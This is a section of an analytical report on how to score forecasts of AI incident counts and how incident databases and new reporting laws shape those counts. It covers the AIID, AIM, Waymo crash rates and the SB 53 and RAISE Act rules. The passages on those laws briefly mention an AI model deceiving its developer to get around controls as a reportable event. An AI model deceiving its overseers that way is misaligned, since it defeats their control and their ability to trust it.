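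With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) is close to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects COVID-19 forecasts for the United States, give a median and 11 intervals.

Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast of 60 hospital beds with a narrower forecast of 80, when the number needed turns out to be 190. Lower is better on both scores they use. The log penalty is 9.37 for the lower forecast and 9.69 for the higher one, because the lower forecast's wider distribution gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score favors the higher forecast, at 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the lower forecast and 128 under the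 higher one, so the higher forecast was more useful, though still badly wrong.

Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a forecaster who knows the true distribution comes first under every proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many questions. Organisers should therefore choose a score that suits the decision the forecasts will inform, and announce it before anyone forecasts.

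### Large counts and growing use

When RPS, CRPS or WIS penalties are averaged over several series, the series with the largest counts contribute most to the result. If a forecaster knows the true distribution and it is roughly bell-shaped, the expected CRPS is about σ/√π. For negative binomial counts with k = 20, that is about 44 incidents when the mean is 340 and 5 when it is 30. Even this forecaster would get about nine times the penalty on the larger series, so a contest that averaged the two would mostly test skill on the larger one.

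Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the penalty. The score then measures relative error. If the true count is 400, forecasts of 200 and 800 miss by 200 and 400 incidents, but they are equally wrong on a log scale. In the negative binomial example, a perfect forecaster's expected penalty becomes about 0.13 for the large series and 0.16 for the small one.

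Logarithms also suit series that grow by a percentage each year, because an error on the log scale is an error in the growth rate. Bosse and colleagues found that scoring European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale changed the ranking of models. It penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak. Missing the start is probably the more serious error for anyone who wants early warning of AI incidents.

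The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. This makes little difference for counts above 5 and almost none above 50. Series that are often zero are worth rescoring with 10 added instead, to see whether the ranking changes. The log score doesn't require transforming the counts, because the difference between two forecasters' log penalties is the same on the original and log scales.

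Taking the logarithm of the penalty, rather than of the counts, makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues overconfident models then scored best. Percentage errors have a similar flaw because they divide by the outcome. Suppose a count is equally likely to be 50 or 200. A guess of 50 has an average error of 37.5%, while a guess of 125 has an average error of 94%, so forecasters have a reason to guess low. Dividing by last year's count avoids this problem because everyone knows that count in advance.

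Changes in exposure can make a good forecast of risk look bad. Suppose a forecaster expects robotaxis to drive 200 million miles and have 600 crashes, or three per million miles. If they instead drive 300 million miles and have 890 crashes, the count is almost 50% higher than forecast, but the rate is 2.97 per million miles, very close to the forecast.

A fair evaluation would score the mileage forecast separately and then score the crash forecast using the actual mileage. With 300 million miles, a Poisson forecast of three crashes per million miles has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 30, so 890 crashes is unsurprising. If the forecaster gives a distribution of crashes for each possible mileage, the two log penalties add up to the penalty for forecasting both quantities together, so the combined score is still proper.

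### Baselines and overlapping periods

Evaluators need a baseline to judge a penalty, because an average log penalty of 4 might be excellent for a yearly total and poor for a monthly one. The baseline could be a simple forecast, such as last year's count plus its recent growth, with a reasonable amount of spread. For healthcare incidents, it can be the equal mix of three simple forecasts. The crowd's first-day forecast beats that mix only if the count lands between 105 and 134, under either the log score or the RPS. If the count landed in the top range, to which the mix gave 25%, the mix's log penalty would be 1.39 and the crowd's would be 3.91.

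Evaluators often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's average penalty divided by the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, although for yes/no questions the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of questions grows. Bosse and colleagues see little problem with using them. Evaluators can avoid the issue by reporting the difference between the two averages.

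Evaluators must compare forecasters on the same questions, because someone who forecasts only quiet months will have a low average penalty without special skill. If forecasters have skipped different questions, evaluators can compare each pair on the questions that both answered.

Overlapping forecast periods make a record look longer than it is. A forecast for February to May shares three months with one for March to June, so a surge in April affects both. Someone who forecasts the next 12 months' total at the start of every month for three years makes 36 forecasts, but these cover only 47 months of events. If the months are independent, the 36 forecasts provide about as much evidence as forecasts for three to five separate years. Series that share causes have the same problem. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test, the most common test for differences in forecasting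 skill, has no widely accepted version for forecasts that depend on one another across several series.

### Checking whether the uncertainty was right

*Verification*, a chapter on assessing forecasts, warns that an average penalty may hide whether forecasts were too high or too low. Calibration checks help to show this by testing whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply.

The usual check for continuous quantities uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecaster's distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Elbashir and colleagues' forecasts were too low in all four years, so their PIT values would all be above 0.5.

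Counts complicate this because probability comes in lumps. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 3 gives 42.3% to two incidents or fewer and 64.7% to three or fewer. If three incidents occur, no single number between 0.423 and 0.647 is the natural PIT value. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give a version that picks one at random:

PIT = F(n − 1) + U × (F(n) − F(n − 1))

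where U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a correct forecast, this makes the values spread evenly again, but repeating the calculation gives slightly different results. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without random numbers. In effect, it spreads each outcome evenly over its whole interval, so that the three incidents add a little to every part of the histogram from 0.423 to 0.647.

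Evaluators hope to see a flat histogram. High bars at both ends mean the forecasts were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. If the bars rise towards 1, the forecasts were too low.

Another check, marginal calibration, compares the average probability given to each count with how often that count occurred. If someone's monthly forecasts give zero incidents a 5% chance on average, about one month in 20 should have none.

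A forecaster can pass both checks and still not be very useful. Suppose the monthly count alternates between about 10 and about 50, and every month someone forecasts an equal chance of either. The histogram is flat and the average probabilities are right, but a forecaster who noticed the pattern would get much lower penalties. The checks can also miss real errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that are too high for one kind of incident and too low for another. Resin and colleagues describe a stronger condition, auto-calibration, which requires the outcomes that follow each forecast to match that forecast. They note that it is hard to check except for yes/no questions, since few forecasters issue the same full distribution often enough.

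Even simple calibration checks take time. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the count only 70% of the time. An evaluator who objects if at least five of 20 forecasts miss would catch this about 76% of the time, and would wrongly object to a well-calibrated forecaster about 4% of the time. Collecting 20 quarterly forecasts takes five years.

### Scoring against an uncertain count

Every score compares a forecast with a recorded count, because nobody observes the underlying rate. Suppose the true rate is 30 incidents a month, and two forecasters use Poisson distributions, the first with a mean of 30 and the second with a mean of 36. The second forecaster gets the lower log penalty whenever the count is 33 or more, which happens in almost a third of months. One month's score is therefore poor evidence about who understands the risk better.

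Late reports can also reverse a result. If one forecaster predicts 30 incidents and another predicts 36, the first wins when the initial count is 31 but loses if later entries raise it to 35. The fairest solution is to score forecasts against the count as it stood on the date specified in the question. Evaluators can also publish scores based on the final count, as long as they keep the original scores. Users who need both numbers can ask separate questions about the initial and final counts.

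Some evaluators remove outcomes that look unreliable. Bosse and colleagues left out about 13% of the COVID-19 observations because the European hub had marked them as anomalies. This may be sensible when a health authority publishes a year's backlog in one day. But a rule that removes any surprising count will favour overconfident forecasters, because it removes the cases where they would have scored badly. The rule should depend on how the data were collected, not on how far the count was from the forecasts.

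Proper scores also assume that forecasters can't change the outcome, but with AI incidents they sometimes can. A forecaster who compiles a large share of a database's reports could delay entries to make a forecast come true. A forecaster could also publish a jailbreak to raise a count of jailbreaks.

Scoring forecasts by range increases the temptation to manipulate the count. If a database is about to publish a count of 135 and an editor has submitted the crowd's forecast for healthcare incidents as their own, holding back one entry moves the count into the range below and cuts the editor's log penalty from 1.69 to 0.32. With a negative binomial forecast centred on 120 with k = 50, doing so would reduce the penalty by only 0.04. Organisers can reduce the risk by scoring full distributions, and they should also bar people who edit the database or submit many of its reports from competing for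 prizes.

### How long it takes to find the better forecaster

The forecasters who said 30 and 36 show how long a contest has to last. If the true rate is 30 and the counts are Poisson, the better forecaster gains an average of 0.53 a month in log penalty. The monthly difference has a standard deviation of 1.0, so after N months the expected lead is 0.53N, with a standard deviation of about √N. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead when

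0.53N = 1.645 × √N

which gives N ≈ 10 months. The calculation uses the difference between the two forecasters each month, because both face the same count and much of its luck cancels out. It also assumes that the months are independent.

The general formula for a rival whose forecast is c times the true mean μ is

N = 2.706 × (ln c)² / [μ × (c − 1 − ln c)²]

For c = 1.2, this is about 288/μ, so the contest needs roughly 290 expected incidents in total, whether they occur over ten months or 290. A similar calculation for yes/no outcomes gives the last column.

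| Expected count in each period | Periods needed with counts | Periods needed with yes/no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 290 | about 550, asking "any?" |
| 5 | about 58 | about 2,900, asking "any?" |
| 30 | about 10 | about 17, asking "more than 30?" |

A badly chosen yes/no question can make the tournament fifty times longer, but a well-chosen one lengthens it much less, and 17 months is still practical.

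Ten months is optimistic for AI incidents, which come in bursts. If the counts are negative binomial with k = 20 and both forecasters allow for that, the wait increases to 25 months. With k = 2, the value that best fitted Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, it is 163 months, or more than 13 years. The gap between the forecasters matters even more. If the rival forecasts 33 instead of 36, the wait with Poisson counts is 37 months instead of 10.

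Convincing a sceptic takes more evidence than being ahead. The contest has to last about 2.3 times as long, or 22 months in the original example, to give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level. Asking about several kinds of incident at once could shorten the contest, but only to the extent that their counts vary independently.

Major disasters are too rare for scores to show, within a practical period, which of two similar forecasts is better. For the years to 2031, the median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute implied 3.0 major AI-driven harm events per 100 years, and the median superforecaster's implied 3.4. If the experts' rate were correct and stayed constant, it would take roughly 20,000 years of outcomes to have a 95% chance that their forecast scored better than the superforecasters'.

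## What incident databases count

The three main public sources for a worldwide count of AI incidents are the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository, which collects "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". All three depend on somebody making an event public. An event goes through about half a dozen steps before it is counted, and at each step it can be lost or duplicated.

### From an event to an entry

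A robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) uses this case to illustrate how the AI Incident Database (AIID) stores events. One headline mentioned the 24 people in hospital and another the 54 who needed treatment, but the database groups both articles under a single incident.

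This event was hard to miss, but a job applicant rejected by faulty software may get a standard rejection letter and never learn that AI played a part. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID may underrepresent harms inside private organisations and in routine administration. Companies that monitor their own systems miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

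Next, someone has to publish an account of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law required people to report AI failures when the database began, so it covers "public incidents" and not all known ones. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events.

For the AIID, a person then submits the story. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) thanks 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports. The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public. AIM doesn't need submissions because it uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. The OECD reports that language models keep around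 10 of them as incidents or hazards, but elsewhere in the same document it gives a daily average of 30.

When a filter rejects 99 events in 100, even a small error rate can distort the total. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 events are incidents or hazards, and the models wrongly accept 0.5% of the other 990. That adds about five false entries a day and inflates the count by half. AIM reduces this risk by having the models check the individual articles as well as the summary of each event. If the articles disagree, AIM uses the most common label, so an event is recorded as a hazard rather than an incident if two of its three articles describe only a danger.

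AIID editors make this decision by hand. They consider whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, whether the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is good enough. They also search for an existing entry on the same event. In Russo and colleagues' data, 3,805 reports belonged to 815 incidents, or almost five each, so an editor who misses a match counts the same incident twice. Russo and colleagues propose software that ranks the most likely matches for the editor to check.

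AIM compares each new event with the 10 most similar ones on file, and a language model decides whether any of them is the same event. AIM gathers further articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death that returns to the news with a lawsuit and then a settlement could therefore produce three entries in AIM. Under the AIID's rules, the lawsuit and the settlement count as further reports on the original incident.

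The last step is to date and classify the entry. AIID editors use the date of the event if they can find it, and an article's publication date only as a last resort. Some harms have no clear date. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts came into use or when the harm ended. Editors must still assign one date, so years of harm count as one incident in one month.

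AIM looks back only one to four days, so a death in 2024 that first reaches the news through a lawsuit in 2025 would normally appear in the 2025 figures. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the information in several databases and listed only a year for incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, which isn't enough to answer a question about monthly totals.

Forecasts of a single kind of incident also depend on how incidents are labeled. By 2024, annotators had applied the AIID's two main classification schemes to only 214 and 188 of its more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. An incident tracker at MIT now uses a language model to classify every AIID entry. Its labels match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' labels match each other, but MIT still recommends treating the trends as indicative. AIM bases its labels on three articles at the time of entry, so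 the recorded severity may not change if a victim dies a week later.

### Harm, near harm and hazards

The word "incident" has several meanings. In aviation, according to a page on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and it becomes an accident if it burns someone. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a mere danger a "hazard." The AIID includes alleged harm and near harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

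An event is a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The AIID therefore counts a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

The AIID column below follows its editors' guidance. The other two columns apply the published definitions, and the actual sorting may differ.

| Event | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
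|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks someone into sending money | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A bank clerk stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Probably an incident |
| Researchers fool image-recognition software with an altered stop sign | Issue, not an incident | Probably a hazard | Probably nothing |
| A lawyer files a brief with citations that AI invented | Incident | Unclear | Probably an incident |
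| A chatbot goes offline for thousands of users | Nothing, unless serious harm follows | Probably nothing | Possibly an incident |

Suppose newspapers cover 20 completed voice scams, 10 that bank clerks stopped and 10 laboratory demonstrations. The AIID would list 30 incidents, and AIM would list 20 incidents and 20 hazards. If banks then stop 15 of the 30 scams instead of 10, AIM's incident count falls from 20 to 15, while the AIID's stays at 30. Forecasters who expect better safeguards should therefore account for their different effects on the two counts.

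Under the AIID's definition, an incident need only be "alleged", so editors record what sources claim without deciding whether each claim is true. If later reporting shows that a supposed deepfake was genuine, they may revise the entry or remove it, so a past total can fall as well as rise.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) changes its rules for what counts as an incident over time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "issue" as a separate category because reports of dangers without a specific harm had piled up in the review queue. Atherton and McGregor published a much longer version of the editors' guide on October 1, 2026. The answer to a question about the AIID's total for 2027 depends on how editors apply that guide and whether another version follows.

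### How many people an entry stands for

An AIID entry can cover anything from one person's suicide to thousands of conversations. In the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six entries described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, which each cover many cases. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the estimated cases. One concerned OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerned chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

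The two matching entries for 2024 each described one person. So in this one search of the database, entries rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, entries about individuals rose threefold, and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

AIID editors can keep repeated failures from filling the list by filing an event as a variant of a known incident when the two involve the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. They may create a new incident instead if treating the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different place or a different response. Ten similar chatbot failures could therefore be recorded as ten incidents, or as one incident with nine variants. Editors can also list a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable deepfake from that campaign as another, so the deepfake contributes to both.

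Duplicates are a bigger problem in AIM. Mengesha and colleagues downloaded its entries on US incidents involving chatbots or content generation and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composites and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Many of the original matches concerned lawsuits over the same deaths.

The almost tenfold rise had shrunk to a threefold one, from one case in 2024 to three in 2025, and even that could easily be chance. If the rate had been the same in both years, at least three of the four cases would have fallen in 2025 about 31% of the time. The larger database was also less complete here than the AIID, which has far fewer entries but had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025.

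Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident databases provide a lower bound, because the true number of harmful events can't be smaller than the number on record. This works only if the allegations are true and duplicates have been removed. Three is a reasonable minimum for individual cases in 2025, but 77 would have been badly wrong.

A lower bound can settle a question such as "Did this happen at least five times?", but it is little help in estimating growth. Recorded cases could rise from 2 to 12 while the true number falls from 1,000 to 500. In the self-harm study, the lower bound hardly narrowed the range, since the estimated true totals were in the millions. Mengesha and colleagues put more trust in trends, because a bias that affects both years equally cancels out. But if journalists become more interested in a subject, the bias changes, and part of the trend is only a change in coverage.

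### Late entries and nowcasting

The record for a recent month is nearly always incomplete. The February 2024 roundup from the AI Incident Database (2024) included these events:

| Event | Date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving | May 16, 2022 | 21 months |
| Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promises a discount | November 11, 2022 | 15 months |
| Waymo cars hit the same tow truck twice | December 11, 2023 | 2 months |
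| YouTube videos spread AI-generated fake news about Black celebrities | January 30, 2024 | 1 month or less |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) now has a page on reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* describes as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. This excludes the further time before someone submits the report and an editor accepts it. A forecaster can measure the whole delay by comparing the database snapshots that the AIID publishes.

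Older events can make up most of a year's additions to an incident database. In December 2022 the AIID had slightly more than 400 incidents, and McGregor and colleagues said the number had more than doubled that year, so editors had added over 200. Yet even a year later the database listed only about 93 incidents that had happened in 2022, so more than half of the additions must have been about earlier years.

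A nowcast is an estimate of the current count that allows for events not yet in the record. One simple method, which insurers use for late claims, assumes that new months will fill up at the same pace as old ones. This invented example shows how many incidents a database listed for each month, depending on how long people waited before checking:

| Month of the event | At the month's end | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
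|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| February | 18 | 26 | 30 | |
| March | 17 | 30 | | |
| April | 20 | | | |

At the end of April, the database lists 33 incidents for January, 30 for February, 30 for March and 20 for April. It looks as though incidents are becoming less common. But the first three months had 50 incidents between them at the month's end and 80 one month later, so counts grow by a factor of 80/50 = 1.6 in the first month of waiting. The factor for the second month comes from January and February and is 60/50 = 1.2. For the third it comes from January alone and is 33/30 = 1.1. The nowcast for April is therefore

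20 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 42

The same method gives 33 for February and 40 for March. The corrected series is 33, 33, 40 and 42, so incidents are rising.

The April figure is uncertain because each early entry stands for about two final ones. If delays are independent, chance alone gives it a standard error of about seven incidents. The three factors are also rough estimates, especially the last, which depends on a single month. The method also fails when the pace of editing changes. If a new volunteer had helped the editors process April's reports faster than usual, 20 early entries would mean a lower final count than 42.

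This nowcast also stops at three months, and the Tesla crash wasn't added to the database until a year and a half after that point. It can't correct for events that never reach the database. Neither limitation matters much for a question about the AIID's total on a stated date, since the forecaster needs to predict only the entries added by then.

### Totals that change after publication

On January 16, 2024, the VPN company Surfshark downloaded the AIID's data for 2023. Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) gives a total of 121, although its quarterly figures add up to 123. Stanford HAI also gave 123 in the 2024 edition of the AI Index. The next edition doesn't state a new figure for 2023, but it reports 233 incidents in 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. The 2023 total had therefore grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, between editions.

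| Year of the incidents | Surfshark, January 2024 | AI Index 2024 | AI Index 2025 | AI Index 2026 | Elbashir and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | 93 (implied) | | | 98 |
| 2023 | 121 | 123 | 149 (implied) | | 149 |
| 2024 | | | 233 | 233 | 215 |
| 2025 | | | | 362 | |

Elbashir and colleagues counted 215 incidents for 2024, while an earlier copy of the database gave 233. A filter on category labels is the likelier reason for their lower count, since late entries would have raised it.

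The revision of the 2023 total affects how fast the problem seems to be growing. The 56% rise compares a 2023 total that included an extra year of late entries with a newly published total for 2024. If both years' first published figures are compared, the rise from 123 to 233 is 89%. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI again gives 233 for 2024, even though a footnote warns that past years' totals change. Either very few late entries arrived or Stanford HAI reused the old figure. If it reused the old figure, the rise to 362 also compares first published figures, and growth slowed from 89% to 55%, although it looks steady in the headline figures of 56% and 55%.

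Ignoring late entries can also lead people to declare progress too soon. Surfshark counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023 and suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. Reporting delay explains some of the fall, but probably not all of it. Even if all 26 incidents added later belonged to the second half of the year, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. Surfshark also had no evidence that safety measures caused the fall.

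AIM's past records have changed more drastically. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier events to match. Cebrian and colleagues' data, from before the change, peaked at 844 incidents and hazards in a month, while Stanford HAI's newer series peaks at 435 incidents. The second figure leaves out hazards, which may explain much of the gap, but joining the two series would show a large fall that never happened.

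Copies of the data can have these problems too. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) reproduces the AI Index's figures, and in March 2026 it still had the April 2025 version. The AI Index has also changed databases. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) quotes that year's edition, which took its count from AIAAIC. If a question names only "the AI Index figure", forecasters have to guess which database Stanford HAI will use next.

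### What companies must report by law

Governments have begun to require companies to report incidents, which could eventually provide a record that doesn't depend on news coverage. So far the laws cover only serious events. The dates below come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline | Applies from |
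|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, injury or death after a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | January 2026 |
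| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The EU dates are later than in the original Act because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

Most AIID entries would fall outside all three laws. A deepfake advert that costs a pensioner $5,000, for example, isn't a catastrophe, and the developer of the AI used may be impossible to trace. According to Booth, more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. The two state laws apply to only a few companies, so their yearly counts could well be in single digits.

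The wording could still affect the count. An early version of the RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York later adopted California's definition. That definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "materially" increases catastrophic risk. Two companies could see the same behaviour, and only one might decide that it was material.

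Forecasters may not see most of these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the state laws don't require public disclosure. But California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027, which could become the first official count suitable for a forecasting question.

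If governments do publish the reports, the totals may jump without any increase in harm. Suppose AI products cause 400 harmful events a year and 20 of them reach a public database through the news. A new law then makes companies disclose another 100. The count rises from 20 to 120, although there are still 400 events. The size of the jump depends on who has to report, whether they can stay anonymous and how strictly the government enforces the duty. These are among the seven design choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

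Short reporting deadlines can also cause a temporary rise in entries. If a database gains 30 entries a month and the usual reporting delay falls from three months to one, about 60 extra entries arrive during the changeover before monthly additions return to 30. Forecasters can avoid both problems by counting legally required reports separately, at least until they have a few years of data.

Companies have a strong reason to report as little as the law allows. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal liability for companies not sharing incident data in the eight years since work on the AIID began. A person who sues over a product has to show that it caused harm, and a company's own detailed record of harms could help them do that. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits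 pending. McGregor says many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, without calling them harms or incidents.

McGregor founded the AIID and has spent years asking companies for such data, but bases the argument on incentives and experience and gives no figures. If the argument is right, voluntary company reports will be a poor source for counts, perhaps poorest for the products that face the most lawsuits. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because officials and companies already share data on software flaws and have less to disagree about. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

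More lawsuits may raise the number of AI incidents in the news while leading companies to record fewer of their own. A lawsuit gives journalists a named victim, a named company and court papers to quote, so harms that once stayed private can end up in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

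## Dividing by use: from recorded counts to harm per exposure

A recorded count is exposure × harm per unit of exposure × the share of harm that reaches the record. All three can change at once, as in this invented example of a chatbot that becomes more popular and safer while journalists become more interested in it:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
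| Harmful conversations per million | 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful conversations a month | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share that the database records | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 | × 1.33 |
| Database entries a month | 10 | 20 | × 2 |

The count has doubled and total harm has risen by half, but each conversation is half as dangerous as before. Working out any one of the three factors from the count requires outside evidence about the other two.

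### Crashes per mile

The best evidence comes from driverless cars, because companies must report their crashes and at least one also publishes its mileage. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis tripled in Los Angeles as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

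| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human rates are for passenger cars in the same cities, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate for serious injuries comes from about three crashes. An exact Poisson interval, which covers the rates that could plausibly have produced three crashes, runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Even the top of that range is less than a sixth of the human rate.

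The human figures are also incomplete, because roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, that rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large difference. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, then judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Counting only those, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Nobody can make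 this comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they must report crashes but not miles.

Waymo's rate may still be falling. An earlier edition of its page gives 0.74 injury crashes per million miles, apparently for the 127 million miles to September 2025 described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). If so, the total rose from about 94 injury crashes to about 182 in nine months, but the miles added in that time had 0.61 injury crashes per million. If the rate were constant, chance alone would produce a fall this large about one time in ten.

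Mengesha and colleagues report a steeper fall for all US driverless cars, from 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. These rates are much higher because they include minor property damage. In 2025, federal rules stopped requiring companies to report some very minor incidents, which could explain part of the fall.

The mileage is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The rate falls with either estimate, but the size of the fall varies widely, because the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and 7.5 with the higher one.

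### Testing the AIID against official reports

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, whether or not it makes the news. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test how well the AIID tracks the real number of crashes. They say the two datasets overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The AIID listed at most four incidents in any month, while California received up to 22 collision reports.

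The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one series that the other explains, in this case 1.5%. Two unrelated series of this length could easily have a correlation that high by chance. Shifting the AIID series by up to six months either way raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, so slow news coverage wasn't the main reason the correlation was weak.

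The correlation is weak partly because the numbers are small. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID listed a random one in 13 of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The AIID series also included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which California's reports on autonomous cars wouldn't cover.

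Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", once using the AIID and once using the official reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the data achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the official data were never in the phase for months without incidents. The two could match in at most 39 months, so kappa couldn't have been higher than 0.4. The result shows that the AIID is a poor monthly guide to crashes, but part of the disagreement comes from applying six phases to a series that is mostly zeros.

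The last comparison used change points, which are dates when the average level of a series shifts. A program found five in the official reports and three in the AIID, and two dates appeared in both lists. Even this partial match may overstate how well the AIID agrees with the official reports. Every date is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests the program checked only every fifth month. That leaves 14 possible dates, and three picked at random would match at least two of the official five about 27% of the time.

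One of the missed changes was in August 2023, shortly before the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations that October. Cruise's collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the AIID showed slightly more incidents after the suspension, as news coverage surged.

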